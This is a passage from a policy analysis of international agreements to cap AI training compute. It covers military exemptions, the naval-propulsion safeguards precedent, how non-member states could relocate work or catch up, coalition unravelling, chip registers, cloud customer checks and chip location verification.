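The state might offer to open everything to inspection except the agency's 3,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a run on these chips would pass the ceiling in about ten days, and they could complete nine such runs in 90 days. The operator could also use software to reassign chips between customers, so inspectors would have to keep checking that the exempt part had not grown.

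If the state exempts the whole building instead, the chatbot company and the laboratory also escape verification, and the site could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The European exemptions would cover only the security work and leave the commercial work inside the law. But if drafters exempted whole sites, a government could shield any commercial data centre from verification by placing one classified contract in it.

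### Which technologies states have managed to inspect

This problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe sort weapons technologies by two properties. A technology is distinguishable if an observer can easily tell its military form from its civilian one. It is integrated if armed forces and the civilian economy use it for many different things, so an inspector might come across more unrelated secrets.

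| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships: the great powers agreed limits and checked them from outside |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel: most states accepted intrusive inspections | Satellites from about 1970: three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

The peaceful and military uses of nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, because the same equipment can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But the plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so inspecting them reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. By the 1970s, satellites were widely used, and their peaceful and military uses were also hard to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and the US government concluded that inspections close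 enough to tell the difference would reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons. That seems right for a rule that permits civilian models and forbids military ones, since the two may differ only in their code. Their view is less clearly right for a cap on the size of all training runs, because an inspector would need to know a run's size but not whom it served. Their study covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test whether states could agree to count chips. Chips are easy to count, but the work they do is hard to identify, which suggests that states may accept an inventory of chips at military sites long before they accept anything more.

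### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear inspectors already have a rule for material that a state withdraws for military use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to make them, but it requires inspections only of material in peaceful activities. A reactor that drives a submarine is military without being a weapon, so it falls between the two. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement deals with such uses. It allows a state to take material out of inspection under an arrangement with the agency, on conditions that Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, sets out:

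- The state tells the agency about the activity and makes clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
- It does not use the material for nuclear explosives during that time.
- Inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use.
- It keeps the agency informed of the quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports.

The agency must agree as promptly as possible. Its agreement covers matters such as timing and reporting, but does not entitle it to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it.

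No state has completed such an arrangement, so nobody knows how strict one would be. Australia may be the first. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, Britain and the United States are helping it to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which run on weapons-grade uranium. China objects that nuclear-armed states have never before transferred such material to a state without nuclear weapons, and wants all the agency's members to take part in deciding how paragraph 14 applies. China's summary of a workshop it held in Vienna, circulated as the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), reports that participants could not agree on who may interpret the paragraph, what counts as classified, or how anyone could check a submarine at sea.

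They also disagreed about the role of the agency's Board of Governors. Some objected that the agency's glossary used to require the Board's prior approval for an arrangement, whereas the 2022 edition requires only a report to it. Mayhew found that during the original negotiations the agency's head proposed that the Board should approve each arrangement, but member states resisted because they did not want one country to block a lawful activity it disliked. The AUKUS partners reject the claim that they will bypass the Board. According to FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a statement from the British foreign ministry, the arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action" once Australia and the agency have agreed it. That wording leaves open whether the Board could refuse.

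The same argument has now spread to South Korea, which began technical talks with the agency in October 2026 and plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* notes that Brazil is in talks too, and quotes a South Korean official saying the main challenge is to verify the fuel while protecting military secrets. At a Board meeting on 18 November, China again asked for a decision by all members, while the United States says the agency can negotiate by itself, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

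An equivalent of paragraph 14 for chips would at least make a state report how many it had withdrawn. But the exemption would be more dangerous than the nuclear one. To turn submarine fuel into a bomb, a state has to remove the uranium and process it elsewhere, which takes time and leaves traces, whereas an exempt data centre can train a forbidden model without moving any chips. Drafters should settle how an exemption works before anyone needs it, because by the time Australia asked, any answer would help or hurt a particular country.

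### Options for sensitive data centres

A deal can work without access to every military site. Coe and Vaynman cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that Iran would have found wider access too dangerous, and that partial monitoring may be enough. The bargain made sense because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and Iran's known supply came from plants that inspectors could watch. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the uranium supply is the supply of chips.

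Inspectors could therefore count the chips that enter and leave a military site without looking at the work. This would protect the content of classified programmes, though a rival would learn their scale, and it would not reveal any training runs. If the count is 10,000 H100s, the rival knows only that the site could perform up to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. That is useful for a bargain like the one in War on the Rocks, which aims to reduce surprise. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the count would show only that the state could reach about 30 times the ceiling, not whether it had exceeded it.

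Negotiators could also cap the size of exempt sites, so that none could train a forbidden model in a reasonable time. The cap depends on the ceiling:

| Training ceiling | Most H100s that stay below it for 90 days | Most that stay below it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft by Scher and colleagues) | 325 | 80 |
| 10^27 FLOP (*A Narrow Path*) | 325,000 | 80,000 |

The cap would have to apply to all of a state's exempt chips together. If it applied to each site separately, a government could link 100 sites of 80 chips and exceed 10^24 FLOP in under four days. No major military is likely to accept a national total of 80 H100s, so only a high cap is realistic. Outsiders still would not see what the exempt chips did below the cap, including running existing models or fine-tuning them for weapons. Inspectors would still need to count the chips, and negotiators would have to lower the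 cap as algorithms improved.

Filtered evidence would show whether a party is complying and reveal as little else as possible. American and Soviet negotiators found a way to do this for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

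For AI, Harack and colleagues propose special verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse the evidence without exposing it. They designed the scheme assuming that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They think it could be ready within a few years if governments invest seriously. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets.

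Computing is harder to filter than missile production. A missile has to leave the factory through a gate, but a training run can finish without anything leaving the building, so the equipment would have to cover all the chips. War on the Rocks adds that the inspected state must be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed, and says this is unproven against a hostile government. Even a series of yes-or-no answers might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the answers until better software extracted more from them. Less frequent answers would reveal less but arrive later. With one answer every 90 days, the agency with 3,000 chips could pass the ceiling on day ten, and its rival would not find out for another 80 days.

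A neutral inspector could filter the evidence instead, examining everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, however, and the United States reportedly used UN inspectors in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. Filtered evidence, whoever produces it, covers only chips that the state has connected to the system. It would miss a secret military cluster, so it still depends on a reliable count of the chips.

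## How uncovered actors weaken an agreement

Uncovered actors can damage a compute agreement in four ways. Restricted work can move to them. They can reach the forbidden capability by themselves while members wait. Their projects can make members suspect one another. And each member that leaves becomes another outsider, which can make membership less attractive to the rest. Each kind of damage depends on its own conditions, some of which designers can influence.

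### Relocation

When a group of countries limits carbon emissions, a steelmaker may close a plant inside the group and expand one outside it. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the cut inside. If members cut 100 million tonnes and outsiders emit 10 million more as a result, leakage is 10%, and global emissions still fall by 90 million tonnes. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) describes a similar risk for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which had to keep production from moving to countries that had not signed.

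A ceiling on training tolerates far less leakage. Suppose that members abandon 100 forbidden training runs, but one developer moves abroad and completes one. Leakage is only 1%, yet the forbidden model exists, and its owner can copy it at will. The bargain described in War on the Rocks would suffer less, because it requires warning of large runs and does not limit them, so members would miss one warning if one run moved abroad.

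Compute work also moves more easily than steelmaking. A developer can send code to rented chips in another country without moving any employees, much as Chinese companies did in Malaysia when US export controls tightened. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split the work among several providers or countries. MIRI raises the possibility that a member government could secretly place its own restricted research in a non-member state, where the agreement's inspectors have no access.

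Work can move outside an agreement only if someone there has enough chips to run it. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 325 H100s, which a modest cloud company could supply. A run of 10^27 FLOP over the same period needs 325,000, more than Colossus 1 contains. Relocation therefore threatens a low compute ceiling much more than a high one. The people who move must also expect to gain more than they risk. They risk little if their home state's law applies only within its borders, but a good deal if it also applies to them abroad, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would require.

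### Overtaking

An outsider can also catch up without attracting anyone. How long that takes depends on how far behind it is and how quickly both its compute and the compute required for the forbidden capability change.

Suppose that the capability takes ten times as much compute today as the outsider can put into one training run. Call this ratio the gap. Each year, better algorithms and data divide the required compute by a factor a, and new chips multiply the outsider's compute by a factor b. The gap closes after

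t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(a × b) years

With a gap of 10, a = 3 and b = 2, the outsider catches up in ln(10) ÷ ln(3 × 2) = 2.30 ÷ 1.79, or about 1.3 years. A gap of 100 would last only twice as long, because the outsider's progress compounds. If a × b is 1 or less, the outsider never catches up.

The value of a is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, but from the cost of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's own view, offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold for the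 compute needed to match a capability that somebody else has already reached, which is what an outsider would be doing during a pause.

For b, three cases cover most outsiders. A state that cannot replace its chips might lose a fifth of them each year, so b is 0.8. One that rents chips on a fixed budget gains only from falling prices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. For an outsider that can buy freely, a rough proxy is the growth in new computing capacity worldwide, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With a tenfold gap, the delays in years are:

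| Yearly fall in required compute (a) | Cut off from new chips (b = 0.8) | Rents on a fixed budget (b = 1.3) | Buys freely (b = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Export controls add less delay when the required compute falls faster. If it halves each year, cutting the outsider off from new chips adds about three and a half years. If it falls 60-fold each year, the same controls add less than two months.

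A state with 10,000 H100s that cannot buy more could put about 3 × 10^25 FLOP into a 90-day training run. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI, which is about 16 times as much. The state could match that run's capability after about 3.2 years if a is 3, and after 1.3 years if a is 10. In China, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a 14-fold gap, which would close in 10 to 16 months for the same two values of a if Huawei's capacity grew as fast as the world market. China has other sites, so the real gap may be smaller.

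Scher and colleagues put the delay at about six months for a US pause alone and a couple of years for a US-China deal without wider enforcement. They cite Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models' capabilities, so their estimates do not depend on a count of chips. If a = 3 and b = 2.5, a six-month delay implies a compute gap of about 3-fold, and a two-year delay implies about 56-fold. If a is 10 instead, the gaps would have to be 5-fold and 625-fold. The next developers after the Americans and Chinese may well be 56-fold behind in compute, but 625-fold seems a lot, so if the higher value of a is right, "a couple of years" is probably too generous. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, which an outsider would still have to do after catching up.

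An outsider might not benefit from the full rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scales, one of which was the switch to the transformer. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for future innovations, outsiders with few chips will gain less from them than large laboratories do. A worldwide limit on the size of training runs might also slow the measured progress. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

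Better data may matter as much as better algorithms, and outsiders can get some of it from the members' models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If members keep selling access to strong models during a pause, outsiders can train on the outputs. This helps outsiders catch up with those models more than it helps them surpass them.

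Progress may also speed up. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the company's base models improved at predicting text much faster that year. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only partly to automation. But Pachocki thinks AI could bring many further advances in this type of model training, in quick succession, as soon as 2027. If a reached 100, an outsider that could buy freely would close even a hundredfold gap in only ten months.

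Members can revise their ceiling as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals ranging from a meeting at least once a year to a revision every couple of months. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, a fixed ceiling loosens tenfold in a year, but only about 1.5-fold between revisions two months apart. The draft treaty's technical body could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. These revisions don't restrain outsiders, who gain from better algorithms and have no ceiling.

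### Loss of confidence

An outsider can weaken an agreement without coming close to the forbidden capability. Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a large undeclared training run. The run could belong to a company in a non-party state, a smuggler's customer or the Chinese government. The first two would call for better controls, but the third would mean the agreement's main partner is cheating.

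A hypothetical example shows how outsiders can make evidence of cheating less reliable. In this example, the partner has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year. Signs of an undeclared run appear with a probability of 50% if it is cheating and 1% if it is honest. Without outsiders, signs appear in about 3% of years, and when they do, there is a 72% chance that the partner is cheating. If outsiders' own projects produce the same signs in 20% of years, signs appear in about 23% of years, and the chance that the partner is cheating when they appear falls to 13%.

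If most signs of a violation come from actors with no verification duty, a government that treats every sign as cheating by its partner will be wrong most of the time. But waiting for better evidence makes it easier for a cheating partner to avoid blame. The partner knows this too, so these outsiders make cheating more tempting as well as harder to prove.

The damage depends on how quickly investigators can find out who is responsible. War on the Rocks distinguishes a secret cluster, which is a problem of detection, from a training run spread across several firms or countries, which is a problem of accounting and attribution. Tools for accounting and attribution are immature. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but the operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against operators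 trying to disguise their work, and the classifiers perform worse when a run is spread over several providers.

A member's breach may be hard to distinguish from an outsider's activity. If a member government secretly paid for research in a non-party state, investigators could correctly trace the computing cluster to an outsider and still miss the breach. MIRI warns that this possibility undermines trust among members. It also describes how an outsider's rush to build superintelligence could break up the agreement. Members would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might leave the agreement and join the race.

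### Unravelling

A state that stays in an agreement gives up something now in the hope that others' restraint will make it safer. Let B be its benefit if restraint holds, L its loss if an outsider breaks through, and q the probability of a breakthrough. If leaving is worth nothing either way, the state stays when (1 − q) × B is greater than q × L, which means

q < B ÷ (B + L)

If there are n independent outsiders, each with a chance p of breaking through, then

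q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If B is 1, L is 4 and p is 2%, the state stays in the agreement as long as q is below 0.2. It stays with eleven outsiders, when q is about 0.199, but leaves when a twelfth raises q to 0.215.

Nobody can measure B, L or p, and a sharp limit between eleven and twelve is only theoretical. The assumptions behind the limit are more informative than the number.

One assumption is that every outsider has the same chance. A single outsider with a 20% chance would use up the whole allowance, while a hundred outsiders with a 0.1% chance each would bring q only to about 0.095. The number of missing states is therefore a poor guide to how much they weaken an agreement.

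The outsiders' chances are also probably not independent, because outsiders read the same papers and may buy from the same smugglers. A published breakthrough could double every outsider's chance to 4%, and the state could then tolerate only five of them. Risk accumulates over time as well. If each outsider's chance is 2% per year, the state could tolerate one outsider for eleven years, or eleven outsiders for one year. Both periods are short for an agreement that may have to last for decades.

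The most questionable assumption is that leaving is worth nothing. If leaving has value R, the condition for staying becomes q < (B − R) ÷ (B + L). R is negative if leaving means joining a dangerous race, and with R at −1, the state would tolerate 25 outsiders. R depends on what the state fears. A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival can reduce its loss by leaving and racing. A government that agrees with MIRI that superintelligence built by anyone would kill everyone can't escape that loss by leaving and would only add another racer, so it should stay even when q is high.

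Unravelling begins when one departure pushes q past another member's limit. Suppose that there are 11 outsiders and that members differ only in L. Three members have an L of 4 and tolerate 11 outsiders, six have an L of 3 and tolerate 14, and the rest have an L of 2 and tolerate 20. All of them stay until one more state leaves after a change of government. That makes 12 outsiders, so the three members with an L of 4 leave. The number of outsiders rises to 15, so the six with an L of 3 leave. That brings it to 21, and the rest leave too. States that leave a real agreement could be more dangerous than the average outsider, since members of such an agreement would hold most of the world's chips.

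Departures also raise the cost of staying. MIRI notes that members have to pay for watching outsiders. Ten members splitting the work of watching 180 other states would each have to watch 18, while a hundred members watching 90 would each watch fewer than one. Companies in member states also lose business to foreign rivals with lighter rules, so they have reason to lobby their governments to leave or never to join.

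Barrett's theory explains why large treaties are hard to hold together even when every signatory keeps its word. In the model, each country chooses whether to cooperate. In one example with five countries, a country that cooperates gives up 4 but provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. A country cooperating alone would have a net loss of 1, two cooperating together would each have a net gain of 2, and all five cooperating would each have a net gain of 11.

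The stable treaty nevertheless has only two members. If either leaves, the other stops cooperating too and the leaver gets nothing, so each does better to stay. In a treaty of three, each member would get 5, but a member that left would get 6 without contributing anything, because the other two would keep cooperating. The larger treaty fails because its members cannot credibly threaten to stop cooperating if one leaves.

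A large treaty can be stable in this model when cooperation brings little gain. If cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, a treaty of 150 countries holds, but each gains only 1. If the cost falls to 4, each of the 150 could gain 146, but the stable treaty shrinks to five countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had similarly concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties achieve little more than the countries would alone.

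Later economists have shown that this pessimism depends on how costs enter the model, and that large coalitions can be stable under other assumptions. Barrett also assumes that countries are all alike and can see what the others do, so the model leaves out the suspicion that hidden projects create. For AI, only the countries that could build the forbidden systems matter, and there are far fewer than 150 of them. Cooperation between two countries is always stable in Barrett's model, so the theory would be fairly encouraging if only the United States and China could train dangerous models. It becomes discouraging as algorithms improve and more countries can train them.

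Fear of a catastrophe can also keep countries cooperating. Barrett (2013) finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries if they know exactly where a climate catastrophe begins and gain a lot by avoiding it. If they are unsure where it begins, coordination normally collapses. The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* support this, and uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be harmed coordination much less. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports another experiment, in which a warning that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10% of the threshold revived cooperation, though not reliably, and a warning that narrowed it to within 30% did not revive it.

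Nobody knows what scale of AI training is dangerous. Estimates of just one input to that question, the yearly fall in required compute, range from 2-fold to 60-fold. This uncertainty works against an agreement because a government that wants to leave can always say that the danger is further off than its partners believe.

A model of technology races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, cited by Scher and colleagues, suggests that more competing teams make disaster more likely. In the model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. Surprisingly, better information about rivals also raises the risk, because a leader who knows that somebody is close behind has a reason to cut corners. An agreement that requires declarations but sets no limits could therefore make things worse.

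AI companies already face a small version of the participation problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well their base models predict text, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept such a cap. Microsoft has published a comparable score for its own model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to do the same, while noting that securities law may keep Anthropic from doing so until mid-December. Developers give up little by publishing a score, but one that stopped at the limit while others went on would lose customers, so getting them to accept a cap will be harder.

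### Why an agreement can tolerate some gaps

These mechanisms do not make it necessary to cover every actor. MIRI itself argues that partial adoption can work if members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

Five companies own about 71% of the world's compute, so an agreement that binds them covers most capacity through a few negotiations. Small owners are then largely not a threat if the ceiling is high, because thousands of them would have to work together to reach it, but a few hundred chips are enough to reach a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Compute is also less concentrated in use than in ownership, so somebody has to check what all the tenants are doing.

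Many outsiders are also far behind. Even Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, and most countries make no AI chips at all. This lag is a good reason to worry less about a typical non-party state, provided that members control chip exports and algorithms do not improve too fast. It is a weaker reason in China's case, and it does not apply to a member's hidden programme, which might start at the frontier. Wherever a × b is above 1, a lag only delays the risk by a number of years.

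The most important reply is that verification doesn't have to catch every violation. American officials defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by a standard they called effective verification. The negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate this meant that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Small violations might escape notice. Similarly, IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, within about a month if it is in a form close to use in a bomb. Ansari recommends the same approach for monitoring hardware on chips, which should reveal tampering but need not make it impossible.

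This standard changes how one should judge a low compute ceiling, which is hard to enforce to the letter but leaves a wide margin between the first violation and a catastrophe. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, and no inspector could stop it in time. But developers have already trained larger models, so the breach would not be dangerous in itself. Suppose that danger begins at a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today. The cluster can put about 3 × 10^25 FLOP into a 90-day run, which falls short by a factor of about 32. If the cluster stays the same size, its owner would have to wait for better algorithms to close the gap, which would take 3.2 years if a is 3, or 1.5 years if a is 10. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have that long to find the cluster.

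Effective verification therefore closes many small gaps, such as late registrations, modest diversion and small owners below a threshold, but not the gap left by a large hidden or exempt stock of chips. A government with 300,000 unmonitored H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in little over three months, perhaps before its rivals had agreed on what the evidence showed. The safety margin also depends on how much training compute it takes to create a danger, which is unknown.

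Somebody also has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. The numbers of inspections that Moscow and Washington proposed in 1963 were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. War on the Rocks observes that they did not come from technical experts. Better equipment could reduce the doubt, but it may come late. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. The total, five and a half to eight years, is longer than any delay in the table for a tenfold gap.

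### Is computing too general to control?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the premise of a compute agreement. Mueller argues that "AI" is a label for many applications of a worldwide system of distributed computing, made up of data, processors, networks and software. In this view, governing AI as such would require controlling that whole system, which would greatly restrict freedom. Mueller would regulate particular applications instead.

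Supporters of compute agreements answer that the chips used for frontier training are a special case. Scholefield and colleagues repeat a common summary of compute's advantages, that it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This answer is convincing for today's large training runs, because an agreement can require a count of AI chips without regulating ordinary computers.

Mueller is closer to the truth about downstream actors. Fine-tuning, distillation and hosting published models take little compute and look like any other computing. Trying to inspect all of these activities would amount to the general surveillance that Mueller warns about. Rules for particular uses, such as hacking tools or pathogen design, would suit these actors better than counting their chips.

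The dispute over training is about how long it will need so much hardware. If the amount needed falls tenfold each year, a run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 100 in two years and one in four. If it falls threefold each year, getting down to one would take more than eight years. Scher and colleagues think the danger justifies restricting research as well as chips, while Mueller sees the need for such broad control as the reason not to start.

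## Ways to bring uncovered actors under a duty

A chip can sit in its registered building and still work for a forbidden customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. Most proposed measures deal with only one of these, so an agreement would need to combine measures. States that never joined would also need a reason to accept any duty. Treaties on the ozone layer and on chemical weapons gave non-members a reason by restricting trade with them.

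### Registering chips at the factory

A register that begins at the factory would help to close the gap for hidden and smuggled chips, because every new chip would have a known holder from the start. If it covered single chips as well as clusters, it would also bring in owners of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. It could work in five steps:

1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and, ideally, a secret key with which the chip can prove its identity.
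2. The chip's designer records the first buyer and the delivery address.
3. Buyer and seller both confirm every later sale. Until the buyer confirms, the seller remains responsible for the chip.
4. Owners regularly confirm what they hold, and inspectors check a sample.
5. The entry closes only when an inspector certifies the chip's destruction.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. Otherwise each seller can say that someone else became responsible for the chip after the sale.

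Ansari rates chip registers as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The records should be cheap to keep. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia and Huawei together will make about 7.4 million AI chips in 2026, roughly half the number of new cars and light trucks that American states register in a year. Checking the entries would cost more than keeping them. A smuggler could copy a serial number, so engineers are studying ways to identify a chip by tiny physical variations from its manufacture.

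Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include a register of chip locations. They consider tracking new chips technically feasible today and point out that it would still work if the number of chips needed for a dangerous cluster fell. This is because a register follows each chip, whatever the size of the cluster. But it would not cover factories in non-party states, and it would not show what a chip is doing.

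A register of new chips would also miss those already sold. To find them, investigators could start with the chip designers' sales records and ask each buyer to produce the chips or name the next holder. If every new chip were registered, they would have to do this only once, because the unregistered stock could no longer grow.

Scher and colleagues would then gather the chips into declared facilities. Their draft suggests that inspectors might have to be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It also asks states to keep unrelated computers, and the secrets on them, out of these buildings. A laboratory with 20 chips would have to send them to such a site and use them over a network, which would cost some money and be less convenient. The list of sites need not be public. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet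 Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Customer checks would cover people who use someone else's chips. They are most useful when a customer from a non-party state rents chips in a member state. They could also reveal that a company from a member state is renting chips abroad, but only if the foreign provider cooperates.

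The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to find out who is behind an account. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers do the same for anyone who rents a large amount of compute. The provider would identify the customer, its real owners and its key staff, and ask about the purpose of the work. As Ansari describes the scheme, the provider would then add up the customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of the legal threshold. It would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

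An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A provider that flagged customers at half the threshold would flag this one at 350,000 chip-hours, which 1,000 chips reach in about 15 days. If the customer divided the run equally among ten providers, it would use only 70,000 chip-hours at each, and no provider would flag it.

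Developers could avoid a compute threshold by splitting a large training run into smaller jobs, much as criminals split a large bank deposit into small ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP, each no larger than the lower threshold in the draft treaty. Providers could detect this only by sharing records with one another. Splitting a run is also becoming easier in practice, as start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections.

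In a 2024 paper on cloud providers as intermediaries, Heim and colleagues found that providers' billing records already contain much of the necessary data, including chip type, hours of use and networking. They rated using these records as "highly feasible". Providers could not yet confirm in detail what a customer ran without seeing its code or data.

Governments have been slow to act on either paper. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. It also required reporting of clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Commerce proposed a rule on customer checks in January 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

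The November 2026 rule on remote access revives the idea for data centres abroad by requiring suppliers to ask how those data centres screen their customers. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* warns that Chinese tenants could respond by moving from Johor, in Malaysia, to the Washington suburbs, where the rule does not apply. A compute agreement would need the same checks for data centres in the United States and abroad.

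Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include customer checks. That seems a mistake, given how much AI work runs on rented chips. Scher and colleagues' proposal needs these checks less because it would put inspectors on site, but an inspector who sees a forbidden run would still have to find out who is running it.

The checks mainly burden providers, who spend staff time on them and lose business. They miss anyone who uses their own chips, and a determined customer can hide behind a front company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains why such checks are especially hard in China, where shell companies can obscure who benefits and commercial work overlaps with military work.

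### Location checks on chips

A location check tests whether a chip is where the register puts it, without sending anyone to look. Satellite navigation would not do, since its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading method measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
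2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server measures the time t between its message and the reply.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than d = c × t ÷ 2, where c is the speed of light.
5. The server compares this distance with the chip's registered address.

A server in Singapore can check the location of a chip in Johor, just across the border, by timing its reply. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away (300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2). Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick reply rules out distant places, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a 2-millisecond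 reply to a server there wouldn't show whether the chip was in Vietnam or China.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher estimate from the same institute, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and the upper figure is about the price of 400 H100s.

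CSET found signal-delay checks more robust than the other remote methods it compared, including video inspections and inventory software, provided that physical inspections follow up the leads. But it warned that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A chip cannot respond if it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship, so a missing response could mean theft or a power cut.

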